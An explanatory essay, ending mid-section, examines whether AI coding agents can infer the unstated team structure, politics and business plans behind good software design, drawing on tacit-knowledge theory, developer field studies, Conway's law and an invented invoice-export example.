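# Can AI coding agents infer the unstated organisational context that shapes good software design?

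## What a coding agent sees and what a design decision needs

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps by reading the codebase (the program's source code), editing files and running commands. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and reorganise old programs. Much of this work involves software design, which means choosing how to divide a system into parts and how those parts will use one another. Whether a design is good depends partly on the code and partly on the organisation that will own the software, including who works with whom, who holds power and what the business will need next. These facts form the organisational context of a design, and people often know them without having written them anywhere an agent can read. The open questions are how much of this context an agent can infer from the records it has, and how it should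 act when it cannot infer the rest.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and code and produces text in response to text. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of the adoption of coding agents by projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as an LLM that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the tools for the model and returns the results.

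*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a research prototype to explain the loop step by step. Before each call to the model, the agent assembles a text from a system prompt (its standing instructions), the task description, and a memory that lists the tools it has already run and their outputs. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool. The tool might search the files, edit one of them, run the tests or consult Git, which records the history of changes to the code. The agent runs the tool, adds the output to its memory and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

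An agent can therefore use only what its model learned in training, what its instructions contain and what its tools return. Usually that means a request of a few sentences, a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) and a command line. Some agents can also control a web browser, query a database or use a ticket repository, where an organisation lists faults and requested work, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). None of these tools gives an agent access to a conversation in a corridor, a budget still under discussion, a plan that only the directors have seen, or what one manager thinks of another. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of teams that build agents for software engineering, described having to ask colleagues why they had written code in a certain way, and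 added that "the model has no way to ask".

The loop also gives better feedback on faulty code than on designs that don't suit the organisation. When an agent writes faulty code, the compiler usually rejects it or a test fails, and the agent reads the error message and tries again. A design that offends another team or gets in the way of a merger produces no error message, so the model treats the task as finished and the loop ends.

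### Design, modules and technical dependencies

Suppose an online shop must add sales tax to each order. Its developers can write the tax rules inside the checkout page or put them in a separate module that the page uses. Customers see the same total either way. This choice is a design decision, and its effects appear later, when someone has to change the tax rules.

A module is a part of a system that people can work on largely independently of the rest. The separate tax part is a module if the checkout page only passes it a price and a country and receives an amount in return. A developer can then rewrite the tax rules without opening the checkout code.

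Two parts of a system have a technical dependency when a change to one may require a change to the other. For example, if a checkout page calls a tax module, and the tax rules change to require a postcode as well as a country, someone must change the page to supply the postcode. A reader of the code can see this dependency because the checkout page names the tax module. Other dependencies are harder to find. If the checkout page and the warehouse program both assume that prices are in pence, switching one to pounds will break the other, even though neither mentions the other.

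Tests check behaviour, so they seldom distinguish a good design from a bad one that behaves the same way. The common benchmarks share this limit. SWE-bench, for example, measures whether agents can resolve real issues from software projects, but *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) points out that it does not measure whether their solutions comply with a team's own product decisions.

### Three kinds of organisational context

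Team structure covers who belongs to which team, what each team owns, and which teams talk to each other. It affects design because when one team's module depends on another's, the two teams have work to coordinate. Conway's law, the best-known statement of this link, is that systems tend to copy the communication structure of the organisations that build them.

Power and politics covers who can approve or block a design, who will take the blame if it fails, and which groups distrust each other. An engineer who knows that a senior manager built the old payment system will propose replacing it differently, or may decide to keep it and build around it.

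Future business pressure means what the organisation will want from the software but has not yet requested, such as support for a new country or compliance with an upcoming law. Two designs can be equally correct today but differ greatly in how much work next year's change will take. Ranking them requires some forecast of that change.

The three kinds overlap in practice. A reorganisation changes the team structure, usually settles an argument about power, and often gives a clue to what the directors are planning.

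### The invoice export

An invented example shows how such facts can decide a design. A company's Reporting team owns a dashboard, and a manager asks a coding agent to add a button to it that exports customers' invoices to a file. The invoices are in a database that the Billing team owns. The agent can either query Billing's tables directly or use Billing's interface, a fixed set of requests that Billing's software accepts and answers. Both versions produce the same file and pass every test.

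They create different dependencies, however. With the direct read, the export depends on the layout of Billing's tables. If Billing renames a column that the export uses, the export breaks, and nothing in Billing's code indicates that it will. With the interface, Billing can rearrange its tables as long as the interface still returns the same results. But Reporting then needs Billing's agreement whenever the export has to include something the interface doesn't provide.

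Three facts decide between the versions, and the repository contains none of them.

- Billing may soon be up for sale. After a sale the database would belong to another company and the direct read would have to go, whereas the interface could continue under a contract between the two firms. This is future business pressure.
- The two teams fell out after an outage. Billing may now be slow to help Reporting, which is a reason to avoid a design that needs its help. But Billing may also treat a direct read of its database as trespass, above all if the outage began with one. Knowing that there was a quarrel is not enough; the designer has to know what it was about. This is team structure and politics together.
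- Auditors require a log of exports. Either version could keep one, though the interface gives Billing a single place to record every request. An agent that has never heard of the auditors has no reason to write a log at all. This is a matter of power, since the auditors can compel both teams.

Someone who knew all this would probably choose the interface, add the log, and ask a manager to settle terms with Billing first.

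A competent agent would choose the interface even without knowing anything about the company, because textbooks recommend keeping a module's internals behind one. This is true of the choice of route, but not of the log. The textbook choice is also right only under the particular facts of this example. If Billing planned to shut the interface down next quarter, or if the company were about to merge the two teams, the direct read might well be better. How much organisational context matters depends on how often it overturns standard advice, which an invented example cannot show.

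### How well agents program

If an agent fails at a job of this size, weak programming is no longer a likely reason. The usual measure of a model's ability is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long human experts need for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

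When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

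The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing the November figure by 2.3 would still leave about 12 hours, more than enough for an invoice export.

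These figures measure programming without organisational context. METR describes the tasks in its earlier suite as self-contained and well-specified, so that they are fair to both humans and agents. It compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer, rather than by someone who already knows the project. It also says that most real work draws on things such as previous conversations and tacit knowledge (what people know and use but have not put into words).

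Results on real or less tidy work are weaker. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, described by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's data supported and 41 times what Google's data supported.

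The data do not show whether missing context explains this gap. Naam's comparison relies on extrapolated horizons, and real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in several ways. Hong also found that models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, and more information about Epoch might not have fixed either problem. The invoice example sets such weaknesses aside by assuming that both versions work.

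### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on coding agents for design has four premises:

1. Good design depends on organisational facts.
2. Many of these facts are unstated.
3. An agent cannot recover them from traces, the records that an organisation's work leaves behind, such as code, commit history, review comments and tickets.
4. Telling the agent, or letting it ask, does not close the gap.

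If all four premises hold, an agent that programs perfectly will still choose badly whenever the choice depends on something it could not have learned. Each premise is a claim about how much or how often, so it could be true of some organisations and not others. The sections below test each one.

The invoice example makes it plausible that good design depends on organisational facts, but evidence for this would have to come from real projects. Such evidence might include more faults or longer delays where the software and the organisation fit badly.

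Recent papers report that much of the context is unstated, which can mean that nobody recorded a fact or that nobody could describe a skill. *Rasoi* (2026), a study of diagrams that help people check structural changes made by agents, observes that in many teams a few people carry the overall picture of the codebase in their heads. Clients also leave out information, often without meaning to. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), their expectations often include criteria they did not think significant, or values so embedded in their culture that they are unaware of them. But human developers also lack context. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes software organisations in which developers know the implementation, other people know the context, and nobody knows both. The agent should be compared with the developer who would otherwise have built the invoice export,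 and who might not have heard about the sale either.

The claim about traces is probably true of some facts but not others. *Correctness, confidence, and context* separates implicit context, which a reader could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which is undocumented and which people have often not consciously put into words. It gives the example of Unblocked, a tool meant to piece together a project's context from notes and conversations, which needs access to all the internal discussions. In the invoice example, an old ticket might mention the auditors, and a reader might guess at the quarrel from curt review comments, but the repository would hold no trace of a sale that only the directors have discussed.

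The sources disagree about whether agents can ask for knowledge they lack. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports that some teams set their agents to pause instead of guessing when the work needed such knowledge, so that a developer could find the person who had it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which proposes packaging a company's knowledge in units that agents can load, therefore goes too far in claiming that autonomous agents in general can't seek clarification through conversation. The harder problem is recognising when to pause. *PRAXIS* (2026), which builds a store of tacit knowledge for agents in specialised codebases, describes an agent that confidently submitted a well-formed solution that failed every test. Tests exposed the gap in that case, but the invoice export passes all of its tests, and the request reads like an ordinary job with nothing to ask about.

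## What "unstated" means: kinds of tacit knowledge

The second premise of the sceptical argument, that many organisational facts are unstated, covers four situations. The fact may be recorded somewhere the agent cannot access. Somebody may know the fact but not have written it down. People may act on it every day and still find it hard to put into words. Or nobody may have decided the matter yet, so there is no fact to state. Each situation needs a different remedy, and all four can arise in the invoice export.

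### Four cases in the invoice export

Somebody has probably written down the auditors' demand for a log of exports, perhaps in a policy document among the finance department's files, for which the agent has no login. The agent lacks only access, which a manager could provide by connecting it to the right folder or pasting the policy into the request. But companies keep some records closed on purpose. If the directors take minutes of their talks about selling Billing, they will not share the minutes with a tool that every engineer in Reporting can query.

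An agent with access to every file in the company might still not learn what Billing and Reporting quarrelled about. The people involved remember, but they had no reason to write it down, and some may have had a reason not to. If one of them is willing to answer, the agent would do better to ask than to guess from the review comments.

Suppose also that one engineer in Reporting is good at dealing with Billing. She can tell which requests will go through as a ticket and which need a conversation first, and she can sense when Billing will see a change as interfering with its work. She can give a colleague a few rules of thumb, but they don't cover most of what she does. She would be more helpful if the colleague showed her a particular design and asked whether Billing would accept it. An agent could ask her about each design, but she could not write instructions that would replace her.

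The sale of Billing could fall under more than one heading. If the directors have agreed on it and recorded the decision in minutes, a record exists but the agent lacks access to it. If they agreed over dinner without writing it down, the knowledge is only in their heads. If they have not decided, an agent that read every document and interviewed every employee still could not infer who will own Billing's database next year, because there is no decision yet.

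The agent could still estimate how likely a sale is, as an outside analyst might, and choose a design that works tolerably either way. That would be a forecast of what the directors will do, which they may not know themselves. The agent could also ask them, which might prompt a decision. It should avoid settling the matter by accident. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, coding agents can turn vague or still-emerging requirements into large amounts of plausible code, which fixes one interpretation before the developer has settled on any. Reading Billing's tables directly would do this on a small scale, because the company would have one more dependency to untangle before it could sell.

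### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. According to Chicago Reference's description of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a book by the sociologist Harry Collins, Polanyi applied the term to abilities that people have but cannot explain, such as riding a bicycle. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of that book, Collins argues that the term covers three different things.

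Relational tacit knowledge is what people could make explicit, at least a bit at a time, but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise what someone else needs to know. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and Collins thinks that people could in principle make this explicit too. Collective tacit knowledge is what people draw from their social group, and he sees no way to spell it out "as far as we can foresee". In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but judging how much variation is acceptable in the finished product depends on standards that a community shares.

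*Correctness, confidence, and context* describes an accident caused by relational tacit knowledge. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase meant values in the software, such as the setting of a valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to let in more catalyst, the program left the valve open and the reactor overheated. Either group could have explained its meaning in one sentence, but neither saw the need.

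In these terms, the auditors' policy and the cause of the quarrel are both relational. The engineer's feel for Billing is mostly collective, since what counts as overstepping depends on what the two teams have come to accept from each other. Somatic knowledge hardly matters to the choice between a direct read and an interface. The scheme doesn't cover an undecided sale, because it classifies knowledge and nobody knows whether the sale will happen.

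Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who knows. So when a developer in the interviews and surveys below reports that the only way to learn something was to ask a colleague, the colleague may still have been able to write it down.

He also holds that machines have no knowledge of their own because they do not share human social life, although he allows that someone may one day explain collective knowledge scientifically. LLMs complicate this claim because they learn from the writing of many people and so pick up many widely shared customs. They are much less likely to have picked up the customs of two teams in one company. *Correctness, confidence, and context* calls the records available for training "digital shadows", which include only the parts of an organisation that somebody captured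 digitally.

### Naur's theory of a program

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is a classic argument that the most important knowledge about software stays in people's heads. Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

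According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond its documentation. She can explain which real-world activity each part of the program corresponds to. She can justify why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

The case against full documentation rests largely on this last ability. Naur held that people cannot reduce recognising such similarities to rules, just as they cannot give criteria for recognising a face or a tune. Following rules also takes judgement, and if that judgement consisted of further rules, those would need rules of their own, endlessly. In the invoice example, a customer might ask for a monthly statement by email. A programmer with the theory would see that this is another export of invoices, which should use the same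 interface and appear in the auditors' log, while one without it might build a separate route that works but doesn't record the export in the log.

His main evidence is a story about two groups of programmers. Group A wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave Group B the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice. In several major cases, Group B still proposed adding features through patches that did not use the compiler's existing facilities and would have destroyed the power and simplicity of its design. Group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over Group B's compiler without Group A's guidance. About ten years on, a member of Group A learned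 that the original structure was still visible but that many kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

The documentation discussed at length the facilities that Group B overlooked, so Group B had the information but lacked a sense of when to use it. A coding agent can search a long document for every mention of a facility and might have caught some of what Group B missed. But if the difficulty was in seeing that a facility fitted the new problem, more documents would not have solved it.

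The evidence is also thin. Naur gives two cases, drawn from his own experience or from people who were directly involved. One concerns a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked with it full-time for years, and they could easily clear up problems that staff with only the documentation and the producer's guidance could not solve. Neither case includes a comparison group with better documents, so neither rules out that better documents would have been enough.

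### Whether newcomers can rebuild the theory

Programmers change jobs all the time, and their successors still manage to maintain the programs they leave behind. When turnover is gradual, Naur argued, newcomers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher's supervision. When the whole team has gone, he called the program dead, even if it still runs and produces useful results, and he wrote that re-establishing its theory from the documentation alone was "strictly impossible".

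Naur then softened this. He doubted that a company would ever hand a dead program to people who knew nothing of the original team's theory. He also wrote that reviving one would be costly and might produce a different theory from the original, with discrepancies between it and the code. He thereby conceded that newcomers can build some theory of an inherited program. But they cannot count on recovering the original theory, so Naur preferred to let a new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

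The computer scientist Donald Knuth accepted that programming is theory building but said it was unproved that documentation cannot convey the theory. He believed that better documentation methods could communicate everything maintenance requires. Miller quotes this dissent in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* and answers it with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. A person could know every true statement about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Miller argues that having a theory is likewise an ability, so no text or video can contain one.

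Miller's argument shows that a document is not an ability, but it doesn't rule out a reader gaining the ability by studying the document and practising, which is closer to what Knuth had in mind. A coding agent can practise too, by changing a program, running it and seeing what breaks. This teaches it how the parts of the code fit together, but much less about how they relate to the world outside. For instance, an agent could not learn about the auditors by experimenting on the invoice code.

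### How much developers rely on colleagues

Field studies from the 2000s describe how programmers acquired such knowledge in their ordinary work. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) observed 17 developers at a large software company in 90-minute sessions. They transcribed what the developers did, identified 21 types of information the developers looked for, and noted the source and outcome of each search. *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010) reproduces some of the results. Developers usually found out what their coworkers had been doing, but they put off questions about which code had caused a particular program state more often than they answered them, and one such search took 21 minutes.

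*Maintaining mental models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) found the same reliance on other people in two surveys and eleven interviews about developers' working habits. It traced many problems to the effort of recovering implicit knowledge, which developers did by exploring the code and interrupting teammates. The developers then kept what they learned only in memory, so the next person with the same question had to start again. The researchers had expected email and instant messages to spare people disruptive interruptions, but found that talking face to face still had many advantages.

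*Software Development at Microsoft Observed* (Venolia, DeLine and LaToza, 2005), a technical report by the same three researchers, also draws on two surveys and eleven interviews. The researchers asked developers which problems on a list they had. The most common was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code (66%), followed by switching tasks often because of requests from teammates or managers (62%) and keeping aware of changes elsewhere that affected their own code (61%). The second problem is partly a result of the first, since a developer who asks a colleague for a rationale interrupts that colleague's work.

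These numbers are about twenty years old, and the survey figures come from a single company. The rationale behind a piece of code may also be purely technical, such as a workaround for a slow database, so the 66% doesn't measure how often developers lack facts about teams, power or plans. The figures do show that human developers also often start without knowing the reasons behind the code. Unlike an agent, they can interrupt someone who may know.

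### The Ford case

When people leave an organisation, it loses the knowledge they keep in their memory. *Correctness, confidence, and context* gives the example of the carmaker Ford, which it says tried to replace people with AI, lost critical knowledge and is now trying to rehire senior engineers. Press reports and Ford's own statements support only part of this account.

The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality* (2026) presents the engineers as workers whom AI was meant to replace. It also reports that experienced people left before passing on what they knew. But Charles Poon, the Ford vice president who described the problem, was vague about why they had left, and the 350 included new hires and promotions as well as returning staff. Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026) reports that Ford hired them over three years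 from former employees and suppliers' staff. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* reproduces a later company statement describing them as internal promotions or new talent. Ford's own account of its quality improvements (2026) puts the number at roughly 300 and does not mention AI replacing anyone.

None of this establishes that Ford dismissed engineers to make way for AI, but Rosenholtz does quote Poon admitting that Ford mistakenly thought introducing AI and feeding it the existing design requirements would produce a high-quality product, and that it paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers. That supports the narrower point that written requirements left out something those engineers knew, though in the design of vehicles rather than software. Ford's later rise in a quality ranking is weak evidence of how much the engineers' knowledge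 mattered, because over the same few years the company also merged departments, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial system and overhauled its software testing.

### What builders of agents report

The most direct evidence about coding agents comes from people who build them. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports on interviews of 60 to 75 minutes with 20 practitioners from 12 organisations, held between February and May 2026, and on a later survey of 80 others about the findings. Interviewees said that much of the project knowledge their agents needed had never been recorded, including the reasons for design choices, constraints left over from a project's history, and the project's conventions. Loading more of the repository into the agent did not supply this knowledge and could bury the parts that mattered.

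Some teams coped by writing recurring pitfalls, constraints and conventions into files that the agent could load, a practice that 83.8% of survey respondents rated effective. Others paused until a developer had found the missing knowledge, which 83.5% rated effective. Others kept the agent's context short and added information only as the task required, which 73.1% rated effective. One interviewee described reconstructing project knowledge from historical traces.

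These percentages record opinions. The study did not compare agents with and without each practice, and the interviewees were describing products they build or ship, which may have made them optimistic. Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies. The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 survey respondents through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, after excluding people who could not describe an agent they had built. They also sent a draft to 15 interviewees, and all eight who replied agreed with the findings. This makes it more likely that the researchers understood the interviewees correctly, but it does not test whether the interviewees were right about their agents.

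The popularity of written files suggests that much of the missing knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, since people could write it down once they noticed that the agent needed it. Some of it was harder to express. One interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* attributed the difference between an exceptional senior developer and a strong new graduate largely to "taste", a sense of where to make a change and what a good solution looks like, but did not know how to define or measure it. A senior developer can still apply that taste to a particular design when an agent stops to ask. Asking helps least when the matter is undecided. A developer who asks around the company whether Billing will be sold will get only guesses, unless the question reaches someone with the authority to settle it.

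## Team structure and software structure: the mirroring hypothesis

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that good design depends on organisational facts. For team structure, most of the evidence for this premise comes from tests of Conway's law. Some studies test whether software ends up with the same structure as the organisation that builds it, and others test whether projects go better when it does. The support is weaker for software than for physical products, and nearly all the studies predate coding agents.

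### Conway's argument

Conway's law comes from *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968), an article in the computing magazine *Datamation*. Its thesis is that organisations inevitably design systems that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". *Harvard Business Review* had already rejected the article because, as Conway later recalled, he had not proved its thesis.

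His argument starts with a diagram of a system, with a circle for each part and a line between any two parts that communicate. Some group of people designed each part. If a line joins two parts, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface. If there is no line, the groups had nothing to agree on. Replacing each part with the group that designed it therefore turns the diagram of the system into a diagram of the organisation. Where one group designed several parts, their circles merge.

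Conway attributed this match to the way design work begins. Somebody has to divide people into groups before anyone has worked out the details, and that division rules out any design that requires communication between groups that have no way to communicate. In one of his examples, a research firm assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ended up running in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

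The weak step is the claim that connected parts imply an agreement. Conway admitted in a footnote that this claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. It can also fail, as in the invoice export example, if Reporting reads Billing's tables directly and the two teams never discuss it. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, allow for such cases, which they call latent dependencies. Diagrams therefore can't establish whether organisations usually match their software, which has to be tested against evidence.

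### Alice, Bob and Carol

Colfer and Baldwin state the mirroring hypothesis as a comparison between two tables, one of the technical dependencies between tasks and one of the organisational ties between the people who do them. A tie can be a communication channel, a shared workplace or a common employer. In their example, Alice does Task 1, Bob does Task 2 and Carol does Task 3. Task 2 depends on Task 1, and there are no other dependencies.

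| Technical dependencies | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | – | | |
| Task 2 | x | – | |
| Task 3 | | | – |

| Organisational ties | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Alice | | |
| Task 2 | Alice–Bob tie | Bob | |
| Task 3 | | | Carol |

The hypothesis predicts marks in the same cells of both tables. Alice and Bob should have a tie because a change to Alice's work may force a change to Bob's. Carol needs no tie to either of them.

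Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save scarce cognitive resources, mainly people's attention. Interdependent tasks keep producing problems that people have to solve together. Nobody can follow everyone else's work, so it saves attention to have ties between people only where those problems will arise. Nobody has to plan this, because people start talking when a problem comes up and stop when such problems no longer occur. A simple system doesn't need mirroring, since people can easily understand all of it.

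The descriptive version of the hypothesis predicts that organisational ties are more likely where there are technical dependencies. The normative version holds that mirrored systems perform well and unmirrored ones perform badly. Evidence for the descriptive version does not establish the normative one. For example, a company whose software reflects an old quarrel between two teams is well mirrored, but it might be better off with a different design.

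### Matched pairs of programs

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) tested the descriptive claim by comparing programs that do the same job but come from very different organisations. In a commercial firm, a small team works full-time in one place under formal authority. In a large open-source project, whose code anyone may read and modify, volunteers contribute from many countries without anyone who can give them orders. If an organisation's structure shapes its software, the volunteers' programs should be more modular, because people who rarely meet will create fewer connections between the parts they write.

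The researchers matched programs by function and size. They accepted only successful open-source projects with at least about 300 source files, to exclude the many written by one or two people. Firms were reluctant to share their code, so some of the "commercial" programs are stand-ins. StarWriter and StarCalc, for instance, began inside a company that Sun Microsystems later bought, and Sun then released their code. Berkeley DB always had an open-source licence, but a handful of people working closely together developed it. Linux appears twice because its closest commercial match, Solaris, was much larger.

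To measure modularity, MacCormack and colleagues used software to find every case in which one file calls a function in another, then followed the chains of calls. In their worked example, file A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F may affect E directly, C through E, and A through both. If the direct dependencies are written as a matrix, its square shows the two-step chains, its cube shows the three-step chains, and so on. Combining these matrices gives a table showing which files a change to each file could reach. The propagation cost is the share of cells in the table that are filled, counting each file as reaching itself. In the example, 15 of the 36 cells are filled, so a change to a randomly chosen file could affect 42% of the files on average.

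| Product | Open-source program | Tightly organised program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

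The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every pair. MacCormack and colleagues report differences of up to a factor of eight, but the largest ratio within a pair is about six. The ratio comes close to eight only between different types of product, such as StarCalc and Linux. The density of direct calls does not explain the gaps. Gnumeric has a higher density of direct calls than StarCalc but less than half the propagation cost, because its calls form fewer long chains.

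Gnumeric still scored much worse than the other open-source programs, so the researchers checked who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%. On the Apache web server, a very modular program, the most active person had made less than 7%. Although Gnumeric was open source, a small team had apparently done most of the work, which fits the hypothesis. But the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the result, and they note that a tangled design may itself have put contributors off.

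Five types of product are a small sample. The two kinds of organisation also differ in goals, location, authority and membership, so the study can't show that communication between developers caused the difference in software structure. Many open-source projects started after their commercial rivals and could have learned from them, although Linux and Solaris date from about the same time.

### What 142 studies found

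Colfer and Baldwin's review covers a much wider range of organisations. They collected 142 studies, mostly from 2000 to 2015, that observed both technical dependencies and organisational ties. Sixty-eight of these tested the descriptive claim. Among the 50 that examined firms or whole industries, 35 (70%) gave strong support, 11 (22%) partial support and four (8%) none.

Those 50 studies cover cars, aircraft and semiconductors as well as software, but three of the four failures were in software. The other 18 descriptive studies examined open collaborative projects, most of which produced software. Ten of these studies (56%) did not support the hypothesis and three supported it in part. Of the five that did support it, four rest on the finding that open-source code is modular, and only one found that people communicated more where their work was interdependent. *Conway's Law Revisited* likewise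 concludes that the evidence on whether mirroring occurs, and whether it helps, is "less clear" for software than for physical systems.

The normative claim has more mixed support. Among 64 studies of firm performance, some of which count more than once, 21 found mirrored organisations that did well and ten found unmirrored organisations that did badly. But 13 found unmirrored organisations that did well, six found mirrored ones that did badly, and 20 found success with a partial match. Colfer and Baldwin point out that scholars tend to study successful firms, so the sample contains three successes for every failure.

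### When matching the teams is a mistake

Most of the mirrored organisations that did badly had fallen into what Colfer and Baldwin call the mirroring trap. A firm organises its people around the way its product is currently divided into parts, and then cannot respond to a better division. This happened to leading makers of photolithographic equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. They struggled even to see the advantages of designs that linked the components in a new way, and each generation of equipment had a new market leader.

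Firms can also divide the work before they understand it. Chrysler gave a supplier a written specification for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers and left it to design them. The supplier misunderstood some of the specification and the design failed, so the two firms started again with face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls. Ten of the studies describe such failures, in which the parts depended on each other in ways nobody had noticed.

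Colfer and Baldwin recommend partial mirroring where technology changes fast. Each group keeps to its own tasks but learns about the parts that others build. Every firm in their sample that did this performed well, though the sample's bias towards successful firms weakens this evidence. In the invoice example, Reporting would use Billing's interface but also keep track of how Billing's database works and how it is likely to change. A coding agent that can read Billing's code could make this knowledge easier to acquire.

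Some firms deliberately break the mirroring pattern. When open-source developers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a close-knit team at Netscape redesigned it to be more modular, although Conway's law predicts that such a team will produce less modular code. Other firms take on dense technical dependencies with outside partners and support them with long-term relationships. Toyota, Honda and Nissan, for example, taught suppliers their methods and set clear rules for sharing the financial gains. So a mismatch between team structure and software structure may be a mistake or a strategy, and a designer can't tell which from the code alone.

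### Coordinating through the work itself

Open-source contributors often work together without the lasting ties that the hypothesis predicts. In FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, developers in different parts of the world worked on the same module on the same day. Colfer and Baldwin argue that shared digital work can replace personal ties if it is easy to understand and change. A contributor reads the current code, changes it, sees what happens, and reverses the change if it does harm. The next contributor responds to the changed code, and the two may never exchange a message. This is called stigmergy, a term also used for the way ants coordinate by following chemical trails left by other ants.

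Stigmergy works only when people can choose what to do without knowing what others are about to do, which is more often true of small contributions than of large ones. Most large open-source projects also have a core group whose members work across the whole system and talk to each other often.

A coding agent already works in much this way, so it may suit projects whose contributors put everything relevant into the code. This approach helps less with the invoice export, because the facts that decide the design are not in the repository.

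### What the correlation leaves open

A match between teams and software does not show which produced the other. Conway thought that the organisation limits the design. James Thompson, an organisation theorist who independently reached a version of the idea in 1967, reasoned in the opposite direction, that firms should group people whose tasks depend on each other. MacCormack and colleagues offer two further explanations for their results. The founders of open-source projects may choose modular designs so that strangers can contribute, and volunteers may avoid tangled projects, so that only the modular ones grow large.

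Tamburri, Kazman and Fahimi (2020), in *Organisational Structure Patterns in Agile Teams*, studied 30 software organisations that had recently adopted agile methods. The most common organisational pattern, found in over 37% of them, was associated with the most reported problems in the software's architecture. But it appeared only in groups less than about a year old, so inexperience could explain the problems equally well.

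The direction of causation affects what an agent should do. If teams shape software, a design that cuts across two teams may decay however well the agent writes it, because the teams will not coordinate enough to maintain it. If software shapes teams, the agent's choice of interface will help determine who has to work together later. In either case, the agent would benefit from knowing who the teams are. A correlation alone would let it guess team boundaries from the code, though it would often be wrong if most open projects do not show mirroring.

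### Whether agents need the mirror

If mirroring exists to save human attention, it might disappear when agents write the code. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace modules, information hiding and Conway's law largely to the limits of human working memory, which the psychologist George Miller put at about seven items. An LLM can take in far more code at once. They argue that boundaries between modules therefore "blindfold" an agent, which then has to guess what lies behind them.

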